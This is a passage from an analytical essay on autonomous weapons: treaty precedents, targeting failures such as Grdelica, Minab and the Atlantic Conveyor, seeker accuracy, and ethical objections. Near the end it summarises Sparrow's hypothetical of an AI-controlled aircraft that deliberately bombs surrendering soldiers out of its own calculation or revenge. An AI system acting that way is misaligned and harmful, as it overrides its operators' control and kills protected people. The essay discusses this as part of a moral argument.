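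The 1996 protocol also gives defenders of autonomous weapons some support. It defines indiscriminate use by how people place a mine, so they have to judge whether its use is lawful when they lay it, possibly weeks before it explodes. The ICRC cites this to support its view that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it. Defenders of these weapons also treat the order to send one out as the decisive moment. But the protocol combines judgment in advance with fences, warnings and a limit on how long the mine can last.

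### What mines and autonomous weapons share

The value of the mine treaties as precedents depends on how much mines have in common with autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, has argued since 2012 that the two are closely related. In a statement that year, which Bobillier reprints in a legal casebook, Matthew Bolton, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes wrote that the two weapons "share essential elements of DNA". Both respond with force to an incoming signal, which might be the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. Bolton, Nash and Moyes see this automatic response as the basic problem, whether the weapon is simple or complex, mobile or stationary.

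Moyes (2019), in *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, put the same idea into terms that a treaty could use. Every system that finds and strikes targets by itself needs a target profile. On this account, an anti-vehicle mine has one too, although it may be only the weight that sets the mine off. Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* calls weight a very poor proxy for military status. A loaded bus can weigh as much as an armoured car, and the mine cannot distinguish them.

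The ICRC likewise calls mines set off by their victims "rudimentary autonomous weapons", while Sari excludes most of them from that category. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because the critics object that the person who lays a mine does not know who or what will set it off, which is true on either view.

Two weapons can share a mechanism without doing the same harm. A landmine and the Phalanx gun both respond automatically to a signal. The landmine covers very little ground, but almost anyone who steps on it can set it off, and it can stay active for years. Phalanx covers a large area of sky for a short time and fires at objects that fly like missiles. If an automatic response to a signal is wrong in itself, then Phalanx is wrong too, and few governments would agree with that. A critic who accepts Phalanx needs another objection to the landmine. The likely objections are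 that its target profile was crude, that it outlasted the fighting and that it killed people rather than destroying missiles. An autonomous weapon may have all, some or none of these faults.

Regulators can still learn from mines without settling whether mines are autonomous weapons. Hughes (2023), in *Learning from Automation in Targeting to Better Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems*, looks for good regulatory practice in older forms of automation, including mines and target lists prepared in advance. Lewis, in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes a framework based on the 1996 protocol as an alternative to banning fully autonomous weapons. People who accept mines as a precedent can therefore disagree about whether to copy the 1996 rules or the 1997 ban.

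### The exemption for weapons that find a single target

The cluster munitions treaty of 2008 is the only one of these agreements that describes, in so many words, a weapon that detects its own target. Cluster munitions scatter smaller explosive submunitions over an area, and many of these fail to explode and kill people later. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), meeting in Dublin, banned them, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all of the following conditions:

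1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out.

According to the article, these conditions are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks of unexploded submunitions. In *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, Jenzen-Jones (2021) applied the conditions to five weapons, all of which use sensors to determine which vehicles in a group they hit.

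| Munition | Explosive submunitions | Weight of each | Detects and engages a single object | Exempt from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes | Yes |
| BONUS (Sweden and France) | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes | Yes |
| SADARM (United States) | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes | Yes |
| CBU-105 (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes | No: too many, too light |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Yes | No: too many |

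Jenzen-Jones credits all five weapons with the electronic safety features, though the self-deactivating feature on the Russian one is unconfirmed. All five also meet the condition about detecting a single object, so what separates the exempt weapons from the banned ones is the number and weight of their submunitions. The Russian submunition would be exempt in a different container, since a rocket that carries five of them passes the test. Jenzen-Jones cites a critic who complains that neither the number nor the weight of submunitions can be shown to prevent indiscriminate effects or reduce the danger from duds.

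This treaty is awkward for people who think precedent counts against autonomy. Its drafters knew that these sensors would determine which object each warhead hit, and they made that ability a condition of exemption. A warhead that fires only at something its sensor identifies as a vehicle seemed an improvement on a bomb that scatters bomblets without sensors over a field. A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly cite the article as a case in which governments preferred a weapon with a sensor to one without.

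But the approval was narrow. The drafters allowed at most nine submunitions, and each had to aim at one object and disable itself if it failed. The ICRC also points to the word "object", which legal commentators take to mean vehicles and equipment, not people. The ICRC treats these limits, like those on mines, as a starting point for rules on autonomous weapons.

When governments agreed to the exemption in 2008, they approved the principle of a warhead that picks its own vehicle but set no standard for how well its sensor must tell one object from another. A submunition that detects and destroys a school bus has still engaged a single target object. According to Jenzen-Jones, older models still in service have only a limited ability to distinguish military from civilian vehicles, though newer ones do better. Article 36 complains that nobody has made clear how likely a civilian vehicle's heat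 is to set off SMArt, BONUS or the CBU-105's warheads.

### Weapons that armed forces dropped or replaced

Critics sometimes add that armed forces themselves have avoided long gaps between the decision to attack and its effect. They often cite the anti-ship Tomahawk, which had to find a ship after a flight of up to half an hour and which the U.S. Navy withdrew in the 1990s.

Officers had good reason to worry about what such a missile would hit, but that worry may not have been why the Navy withdrew it. The Cold War had just ended, so the Soviet fleet that the missile was meant to sink no longer posed the same threat. The Navy had also used the land-attack version successfully in the 1991 Gulf War. It has since developed another anti-ship Tomahawk, the Maritime Strike version, with a new seeker, which suggests that it had not rejected long-range homing on principle. It may have wanted better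 sensors and better information about the target, or simply faced a different enemy.

The attempts to kill Osama bin Laden are better evidence that commanders dislike delay. In August 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan where it expected him to be. The 9/11 Commission reported an official estimate that the strike killed 20 to 30 people and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. At each later opportunity, officials again had to know both where he was and where he would be several hours later, because it took that long to make a decision, prepare the missiles and fly them to the target.

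In September 2000, an unarmed Predator drone filmed a tall man in white robes near Kandahar. Analysts later judged that he was probably bin Laden. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had already warned that a confirmed location would not be enough without evidence of bin Laden's movements that gave some assurance he would stay there. The drone's camera had greatly improved the information, but the available missiles were still hours away.

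An armed Predator removed most of that delay. The operator could watch a target, fire a Hellfire missile from the same aircraft and see it hit within about half a minute. Armed Predators began flying over Afghanistan in October 2001. Hipple writes that the aircraft was conceived to fill a gap in cruise missile capability after a failure to strike bin Laden in 2000. This is roughly right about the motive, but the cruise missile strike was in 1998, and in 2000 nobody had a weapon close enough to use. The Air Force had also begun planning to arm the Predator before the September flights. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, drones had found targets that left before other aircraft could attack them.

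Both delay and doubts about intelligence hampered the hunt for bin Laden. Officials had already doubted their source in December 1998. In May 1999, reports placed bin Laden in and around Kandahar for several days, so a few hours' delay should have mattered less, but officials again held back, mainly because they did not trust the intelligence. They were also more cautious because the American air force had just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Planners had chosen the wrong building, so a faster missile would not have prevented that mistake.

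The armed Predator shortened the time lag and left the choice of target to a person. The Tomahawk that entered service in 2004 still had a long flight, but operators could redirect it on the way. Both show that armed forces will pay for more recent information and the ability to decide later when they can get them. But they paid to hit more targets, not because they thought it wrong to leave a weapon unsupervised. If an enemy jams the communication links, the same interest in hitting targets may lead them to buy weapons that need no link.

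The cancelled American weapons support the critics' case even less. The best documented is SADARM, an artillery shell with two sensor-fuzed submunitions. Jenzen-Jones reports that the Army stopped buying it in the 2000 financial year, largely because of its reliability and cost. American troops fired 108 of the shells, carrying 216 submunitions, in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed 48 vehicles. Two artillery officers wrote afterwards that field commanders had asked for SADARM in place of massed artillery fire.

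The Army later returned to the same kind of weapon, ordering 1,250 BONUS shells for $71 million in April 2018, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, a country profile by a group that tracks compliance with the two bans. Each shell cost about $57,000, within the $50,000 to $60,000 that officials had once estimated for further SADARM production. The Army evidently had no objection in principle to a shell whose sensors determine which vehicle it hits.

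Tacit Rainbow, a missile designed to circle while waiting for enemy radars to transmit, would have resembled the Harpy more closely, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 1991 after delays and rising costs. The Air Force also spent years on LOCAAS, a small winged munition designed to search for vehicles with a laser sensor, but never bought it for regular service. These projects show that wide-area search was difficult and expensive with the technology of the time. A cheap drone with a modern processor may not have the same problems.

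Politics played a part in the end of the CBU-105. Its maker, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop production. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor quotes the company's explanation that orders had fallen and "the current political environment has made it difficult" to obtain approval for sales. But the public campaign was against cluster munitions, above all because of the duds they leave behind. Investigators had photographed one of the bomb's warheads lying unexploded in Yemen in 2015. The campaign shows that public pressure can end production of a weapon with sensors, though people were not protesting about the sensors.

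### How routine use can lower the standard

The harm done by mines was visible enough to make governments act. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international norms, are more concerned with weapons that reduce human control without any announced change. In *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, they argue that norms form in two ways. Governments negotiate some of them openly, as they do in Geneva. Others grow out of the routines of armed forces as they develop, test and operate weapons, which create an understanding of what is normal that nobody has debated or written down.

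Air defence shows how this can happen. Missiles arrive quickly, so engineers automate the detection, tracking and classification of objects in the sky. An operator still gives the final approval, but most of what the operator knows about the object comes from the system recommending the shot. The operator may have only seconds to decide and no independent information to check the recommendation against. If the armed forces still call this human control, designers of the next weapon can promise the same amount of control and appear to meet the standard.

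Bode and Huelss illustrate this with Patriot, whose operators only had to make the final decision to launch. In 2003, a Patriot crew in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had misclassified as a missile. The operators lacked the information to challenge the error. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, and Bode and Huelss doubt that anyone can meaningfully supervise that. They also cite a 2017 count of at least 154 weapon systems with autonomous features that support targeting. In many of these, a person still decides whether to fire, so the figure is not a count of autonomous weapons.

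Bode and Tom Watts examined air defence more closely in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argue that operators need to understand how the system identifies targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's output. In their account, automation has left operators with a small role that is often impossible to perform well. Operators are supposed to catch the system's rare mistakes, but have little to do until one occurs.

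If Bode and her colleagues are right, much of the acceptance that defenders of autonomous weapons cite as precedent came about without anyone deciding on it. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that such routines may fall short of the uniform and widespread practice that creates customary law, but they think the routines still make it harder to negotiate a stricter standard later. A government that proposed one might have to admit that its own air defences did not meet it.

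The evidence does not fully support the claim that states have come to regard weak control as acceptable. Bode and Huelss write that nobody called the use of Patriot into question over its fatal incidents, yet they also quote a report that a Pentagon advisory panel thought the system had been given too much autonomy. The panel did not get Patriot withdrawn, but somebody in authority had recognized the problem. A government may keep using a weapon because it is content with it, or only because it has no better way to stop a missile.

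Bode and Huelss also name cruise missiles among the weapons that have set a low standard for human control. Their evidence comes from air defence and does not easily apply to cruise missiles. Planners identify a land-attack Tomahawk's target before launch, so the crew are not asked to approve a target that the missile has identified. Using cruise missiles may accustom people to losing contact with a weapon, but it gives them no practice in deferring to the targets a weapon selects.

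The ICRC gives a more favourable account of present practice. It says that people supervise almost all autonomous weapons, can intervene, and mostly use them where there are no civilians. The exception is mines, which it notes armed forces used much less carefully, with consequences that led to the treaties. The ICRC agrees with Bode and Huelss that a human is usually present, but they differ over how much that presence achieves. To settle this, one would need to know how often operators refused wrong recommendations and how often they accepted them, not just how many systems are supervised.

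The ICRC also fears that the restraint will not last. Armed forces are becoming interested in swarms and loitering munitions for offensive use, which would extend autonomous attack to more kinds of targets and to more crowded places. If that happens, people may cite the careful use of Phalanx at sea to justify much less careful use of autonomous weapons on land.

### What the restrictions leave alone

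Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the treaties restrict a fairly narrow set of weapons. Most rules cover mines that their victims set off, or explosives that remain dangerous after a battle. The 1907 convention requires only that torpedoes become harmless after a miss. No treaty bans cruise missiles or homing torpedoes, although governments have been able to object to homing torpedoes since 1943.

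Governments leave many things unregulated because they cannot agree or because little harm has come to their attention, so a lack of prohibition does not amount to approval. Homing torpedoes, for example, have mostly been used against warships and submarines in wartime, far from towns. Still, the lack of prohibition limits what critics can claim, because governments did not treat every gap between a human decision and its effect as a danger. They restricted weapons that had harmed many civilians or that they feared would.

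The ICRC answers that waiting for the harm is a mistake. It cites as the most successful bans the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, both adopted before armies had used the weapons widely. These bans show that governments can act early, but they don't show that autonomy is a reason to do so, because they concern the injuries a weapon causes, not delay or the choice of target. The lasers were also easier to ban because few armies depended on them. Many navies, however, rely on automatic guns to stop incoming missiles, and a ban on autonomous weapons would have to accommodate them.

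If the one-hour rule of 1907 applied to newer weapons, it would prohibit a Harpy that circles for 2.7 hours beyond human control. It would also prohibit an early Tomahawk on a flight of an hour and 45 minutes, although people had chosen its target precisely. It would permit HARM, which lands within five minutes, whether or not anyone had picked out a radar. The 30-day limit of 1996 would permit all three. The cluster munitions treaty would too, because each carries a single warhead. A rule that prohibited the Harpy but not the Tomahawk would have to depend on whether a person or the weapon finds the target. The Mine Ban Treaty comes closest to such a rule, since it distinguishes a charge that a soldier fires from one that its victim sets off, but it applies only to anti-personnel mines.

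## What went wrong when time passed and when the seeker chose

A rule that depends on who finds the target is easier to defend if weapons that find their own targets fail in ways that a Tomahawk does not. Accidents offer a rough test of whether they do. In a stale-fact failure, the weapon hits the point that people chose, but their information about that point was already out of date at launch or became outdated during the flight. In a wrong-object failure, people choose one object and the seeker locks on to another.

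### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. They were many miles away, watching the bridge on a five-inch screen. As the bomb arrived, a passenger train ran on to the bridge, and the bomb cut one of its coaches in half. The bridge was still standing, so the crew aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reported at least ten deaths. Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20.

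The committee considered the bridge a legitimate military objective and concluded that the crew had not deliberately attacked the train. In the cockpit video, the crosshairs stay on the bridge, and the train comes into view only when the bomb is in flight.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to react. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that the train appeared with less than a second to go, too late to steer the bomb away. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the attack, thought the crew had considerably longer. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* cites a German newspaper's discovery that NATO had shown the video at three times its true speed, which made the train seem to race towards the bridge. A NATO spokesman said that analysts speeded up tapes to get through them all. The committee answered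 that even on Wenz's estimate the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds. At a plausible speed of 90 km/h, a train covers 200 metres in eight seconds, about four times the estimated length of the bridge.

The committee found no grounds to investigate the first bomb. By the time the crew released the second, they knew about the train. The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb, but agreed not to recommend an investigation. Clark said that smoke and cloud hid the bridge on the second approach, and that the train had slid forward since the first hit. If so, the crew were again relying on outdated information about where the train was.

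This case suggests that having a human watch until impact does not always solve the problem of delay. The operator was watching and could steer the bomb for most of its flight, but was concentrating on the aim point and did not notice the train. A video link helps to cancel a strike only if the operator has time to notice a reason for cancelling it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

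The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military inquiry, then at a preliminary stage, held the United States responsible and identified the weapon as a Tomahawk. Outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. A U.S. official and a person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account.

The school stood inside the walled compound of a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than ten years before the strike. A U.S. official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the information was not shared widely enough between agencies, and the people who prepared the targets did not know.

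The damaging delay therefore came before launch, between the last proper check of the building and the day planners sent a missile at it. The missile's flight had almost nothing to do with the error, because a Tomahawk flies for less than two hours even at full range, and the building had changed more than ten years earlier. The satellite link on current Tomahawks would not have helped, because a controller redirects a missile only after learning of a reason to do so.

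There were safeguards against this. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped updates to it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN account in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

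The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On 19 May, the head of U.S. Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held on to it since, Egypt Independent reports. In June, President Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the United States had carried out the attack.

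A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions first. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reported in September that the mission had found such grounds for the strikes on the school and on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for Antiwar.com, reports that the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray, and concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story on Ynet, reports the investigators' view that those forces acted recklessly.

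The American officials' accounts suggest that the planners aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. Whether or not they knew, the missile went where they sent it, and the failure was in how they had chosen and checked the target.

### Whether AI was to blame

American forces planned the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. O'Connor writes that American and Israeli forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor cites press reports that attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

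Former officers and people familiar with the campaign gave a different explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, the reviewers could have asked for image-comparison software to look for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone did. AI was mainly helping to find unknown or moving targets.

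The two explanations are compatible. Software that lets planners prepare hundreds of strikes quickly may leave reviewers less time for each one, even if it did not suggest the school. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis thinks AI that only copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster. But in the account CNN obtained, the software gave the right warning and people bypassed it, which makes it hard to put most of the blame on software.

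Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can search far more information than a human analyst. The school was easy to find, and according to Reuters it even appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that some targeting experts hope targets will be checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies flagged for a person to review. Such a check might well have caught the school. But a flag helps only if somebody acts on it, and in the Minab case officials had reportedly ignored alerts from the software they already used.

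Whatever part AI played in the planning, the missile did not select the school in flight, so the Minab strike provides little direct evidence about autonomous weapons. It does show that people can get a target badly wrong even when it cannot move and they have had years to examine it.

### The Exocets of 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets at a group of British warships. The Exocet is a French anti-ship missile that, like Harpoon, turns on its own radar near the end of its flight. The pilots probably wanted to hit HMS Hermes, one of two aircraft carriers in the group, but their missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship, and twelve people aboard died. A minister told Parliament that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the container ship at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983).

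*Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022) reconstructs the attack from the board of inquiry's report, ships' logs and interviews with witnesses. Brooks had served on the ship as an officer. The pilots flew low with their radars off and climbed twice for a brief look. On the second look they saw two large ships behind a smaller one, chose the largest and released their missiles within 30 miles of it. The missiles flew at about ten miles a minute, so the flight took three minutes at most.

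Meanwhile, the frigate Ambuscade fired chaff, a cloud of reflective material that shows up on radar like a ship. When the missiles were about five miles from their target's expected position, their radars switched on. In Brooks's reconstruction, they probably locked on to the chaff briefly, flew through it and had to search again. Two large ships, Hermes and the Atlantic Conveyor, were then ahead of them. Hermes was pointing straight at the missiles, which made it a small radar target, but the Atlantic Conveyor was side-on. One or both missiles registered the Atlantic Conveyor as the larger ship and turned towards it.

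The container ship was side-on because it had just obeyed an order from Hermes to turn to a heading of 040 degrees. Brooks suspects a miscommunication, since a turn of 40 degrees to port would have put the ship's stern towards the missiles, as the British had planned. That is a guess, and the British admiral's account does not put Hermes in the missiles' path. But the admiral and Brooks agree that the missiles searched for a new target after passing through the chaff.

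The delay contributed little to this error. A ship at 30 knots moves less than 3 km in three minutes, so the area it could have reached was small. The missiles went wrong because the British were trying to deceive them and because several ships were close together. Which ship they hit may have depended on which way each ship was pointing, which the pilots could neither know nor control at launch.

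The Atlantic Conveyor was the wrong ship, but it was almost certainly a lawful target because it carried military helicopters and cluster bombs. The commander of the British land forces called its destruction the "most serious loss of the war". A weapon that hits the wrong object does not necessarily harm civilians, or even disappoint the side that fired it.

There is also a complete count of these Exocet firings, which is rare in this subject. Argentina had five air-launched Exocets. Its pilots had fired two on 4 May at HMS Sheffield, a destroyer on the edge of the British group, apparently because it was the first warship they found. They fired the last on 30 May, some 20 miles from the carriers. According to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*, the missile's radar picked up the frigate Avenger, then chaff deceived the missile and it fell into the sea. None of the five hit a carrier,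 and in three of the five launches the missile's radar locked on to something other than the ship the pilots probably wanted. Five firings against an alert fleet are too few to give a general error rate, but they show how often a seeker can lock on to an unintended target when an enemy is working to mislead it.

### The freighter on the missile range

On 12 December 1988, an American F/A-18 from the carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon carrying no explosive at a target ship during an exercise off Hawaii. There was no enemy and no chaff, but the missile struck the Jagvivek, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, about 80 miles north-west of Kauai, and killed a member of the crew.

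The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) gives the Navy's explanation that the pilot had fired close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile to guide on it instead of the original target". The pilot fired from beyond visual range of both ships, and at the speed and nominal range the Navy gave, the missile could have flown for about six minutes at most. The newspaper's shorter report, *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*, adds that the intended target was a hulk and that the Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean to merchant ships.

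The Navy said it had announced the closure four days earlier, and that its standard practice was to search the area before firing. The freighter's captain said the missile range had given the ship a course to steer and told the crew, 40 minutes before the impact, that they were clear of the danger area. The Navy promised to investigate that claim. If the captain was right, the message was either wrong when sent or out of date by launch. A freighter at 15 knots travels more than 18 km in 40 minutes.

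A stale or mistaken belief contributed to this failure too. The people running the exercise thought the hulk was the only ship the seeker could find. An unguided shell would still have landed near the hulk, but the Harpoon's seeker steered it into the freighter.

### Comparing the failures

| Case | Weapon and interval | What people chose | What happened | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
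| Grdelica, 12 April 1999 | Guided bomb; probably less than 7 or 8 seconds to react | A bridge | A train ran on to the bridge during the flight; at least 10 dead | Tribunal committee: lawful target, no investigation, divided views on the second bomb |
| Minab, 28 February 2026 | Tomahawk; under two hours' flight, facts more than ten years out of date | A building they took for part of a base | The building was a school; at least 157 dead | Pentagon report unpublished; UN mission: reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime |
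| Atlantic Conveyor, 25 May 1982 | Two Exocets; three minutes at most | Probably HMS Hermes | The missiles locked on to a container ship; 12 dead | British government: missiles failed to acquire a warship |
| Jagvivek, 12 December 1988 | Harpoon without explosive; about six minutes at most | A target hulk | The missile locked on to a freighter; 1 dead | Navy: missile guided on the freighter instead of the target |

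At Grdelica and Minab, people chose the exact point the weapon hit. How well that choice protected civilians depended on the information behind it, which at Minab was very poor. Critics of autonomous weapons sometimes write as if a human choice of target protected civilians by itself.

This does not show that all these weapons carry the same risks. The train could not have drawn the bomb away from the bridge, and a land-attack Tomahawk does not search for a better target near its coordinates. A navigation error can make the Tomahawk miss, but the missile cannot mistake one building for another that resembles it, because only a weapon that can accept more than one object as its target can make that error.

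Shortening the delay would also do little to prevent wrong-object failures, since both of these happened within about six minutes of launch. A navy can reduce the risk by checking the area more thoroughly, narrowing the seeker's search or improving its ability to tell ships apart. None of those measures would have protected the school at Minab, where somebody needed to check the target list.

People can also misidentify an object they can see. Two days after the Grdelica attack, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, and about 70 to 75 civilians died. Aircrew looking with the naked eye from 15,000 feet had taken the vehicles for a military convoy. The mistake did not depend on anything changing during the bombs' flight or on a seeker locking on to the wrong vehicle. NATO said the vehicles looked like tractors in the cockpit video, so by its account the video was more accurate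 than the aircrew's own view.

People stopped the attack at Djakovica, although defenders of autonomous weapons can still use the case to argue that a machine might have done better. At around 12:40 somebody expressed doubt about the target, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size, and at about 13:00 an order suspended the bombing until the crews could verify it. The tribunal's committee gave this as one reason for not recommending an investigation. The doubt came too late for many people in the convoy, but it came from knowing how Serb forces behaved, which a vehicle-recognition sensor would not necessarily know.

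A machine can also check a target without choosing one. A cruise missile could carry a sensor that can only cancel an attack, for example when it detects a train on a bridge. The missile still could not select another target, so it could not commit a wrong-object error. It might abandon some lawful attacks, but it would reduce the risk of attacking on outdated information. Minab and Grdelica are therefore reasons for better checks, by people or machines, but not for letting the weapon choose its own target.

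An autonomous weapon can fail in both ways. Civilians can enter the area after its users have checked it, and the sensor can then mistake one of their vehicles for a target, as happened on a small scale with the Jagvivek.

Four cases cannot show which failure is more common. Nobody has published what share of Harpoons or Tomahawks hit the right target. The cases that become known are also unusual. NATO had a video of the Grdelica attack, and the number of children killed at Minab made it impossible to ignore. If a missile hits one enemy warship when the pilot wanted another, people outside that air force may never learn of the mistake. Even for the Atlantic Conveyor, one of the best-documented attacks of its war, historians still disagree about which ship the pilots had selected.

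### How accurately current seekers recognise targets

The Exocets fired in 1982 apparently homed in on whichever ship reflected more of their radar signal. Newer seekers can compare detailed images with stored or learned examples, so the old errors are weak evidence of how often current missiles select the wrong target.

Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that traditional homing missiles are predictable because they can attack only certain predefined kinds of target and cannot depart from their programmed sequence. The Harpoon that hit the Jagvivek may have been predictable in this sense. It detected a ship and followed it, as its designers intended. But the Navy could not predict which ship it would follow without also knowing which ships were there.

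Armed forces and manufacturers seldom publish test results for missile seekers, so the available figures come mostly from related software. Air Force Times reports that Maven, which searches surveillance images for analysts, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Bloomberg published these Pentagon figures in 2024, and image recognition has improved since then. Maven also works under different conditions from a missile seeker, which is much closer to its target but has only seconds to classify it.

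More recently, manufacturers in Ukraine have fitted small attack drones with software that can find and follow a target. One manufacturer, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This task is closer to a missile seeker's, but the figure is one manufacturer's estimate of how many targets the software finds, and it does not cover how often the software mistakes something else for a target.

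That second rate matters more to civilians. A drone that fails to recognise a camouflaged tank wastes a flight, but one that mistakes a tractor for a tank may kill the driver. A single accuracy figure can hide this difference. CEPA's article, written around 2024, reports that the best object-detection software scored 65% for mean average precision on a popular benchmark. This measure combines how many objects the software finds with how many of its detections are correct, so the score does not mean a 35% chance of attacking the wrong thing.

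Even separate rates would not be enough, because the share of correct choices also depends on the mix of vehicles the seeker encounters. Suppose a seeker accepts 90% of the rocket launchers it sees and 5% of the lorries. In a desert with equal numbers of launchers and lorries, about 95% of the vehicles it accepts will be launchers. On a road with 100 lorries for every launcher, the figure falls to about 15%, even though the seeker's acceptance rates have not changed.

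An enemy can also change those rates. The British used chaff against the Exocets, and crews in Ukraine hide their vehicles from drones. An enemy who knows what a seeker looks for can make a tank resemble a lorry, or put a decoy tank beside a road that civilians use. Tests against vehicles parked in the open would be a poor guide to how the seeker would perform under those conditions.

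## Whether the moral objections also condemn a cruise missile

Some critics would reject autonomous weapons even if their seekers never made a mistake. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, writes that one could imagine a "technologically perfect Killer Robot" that obeys the laws of war and still oppose it. Test results cannot settle this objection, but comparing autonomous weapons with cruise missiles can help. If the objection applies equally to both, it does not explain what is wrong with autonomous weapons in particular. It might still be sound, since cruise missiles could also be wrong, but few critics of autonomous weapons want to ban cruise missiles.

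Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that killing in war is ethical only if the killer also risks death. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), the lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti, who themselves consider autonomous weapons unlawful, answer that this objection applies equally to drones, cruise missiles and high-altitude bombing. Heller quotes the passage.

A fair comparison is between an early Tomahawk with no satellite link and a hypothetical loitering munition with the same warhead and no link. The Tomahawk is an hour into its flight towards a command post that planners have chosen, while the loitering munition is an hour into its search for any vehicle that matches the profile of a command vehicle. Nobody can recall either weapon, but people chose the particular target before launch only for the Tomahawk.

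### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He regards this as the least that soldiers owe their enemies, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted revenge for other robots. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers of the risk, and that they could not have predicted what the machine would learn. The officer who sent it did not control its choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that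 nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so using such a machine would be unethical.

Sparrow lists cruise missiles among existing "autonomous weapon systems", but does not direct his argument at them. He says that "autonomous" usually means only fire-and-forget, and that such weapons raise no ethical questions "beyond those raised by other modern long range weapons". An officer who launches a Tomahawk, like one who orders artillery fire, accepts the risk that the weapon will miss its target and remains responsible if it does.

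The objection therefore does distinguish Sparrow's robot from a cruise missile, but that robot is very different from the loitering munition. It acts on its own beliefs, desires and values, and revises its beliefs from experience, while the munition only compares what it senses with a stored profile. If the munition hits an ambulance, the officer who launched it took a known kind of risk, much as an artillery officer does. Sparrow accepts that the weapons that existed in 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray.

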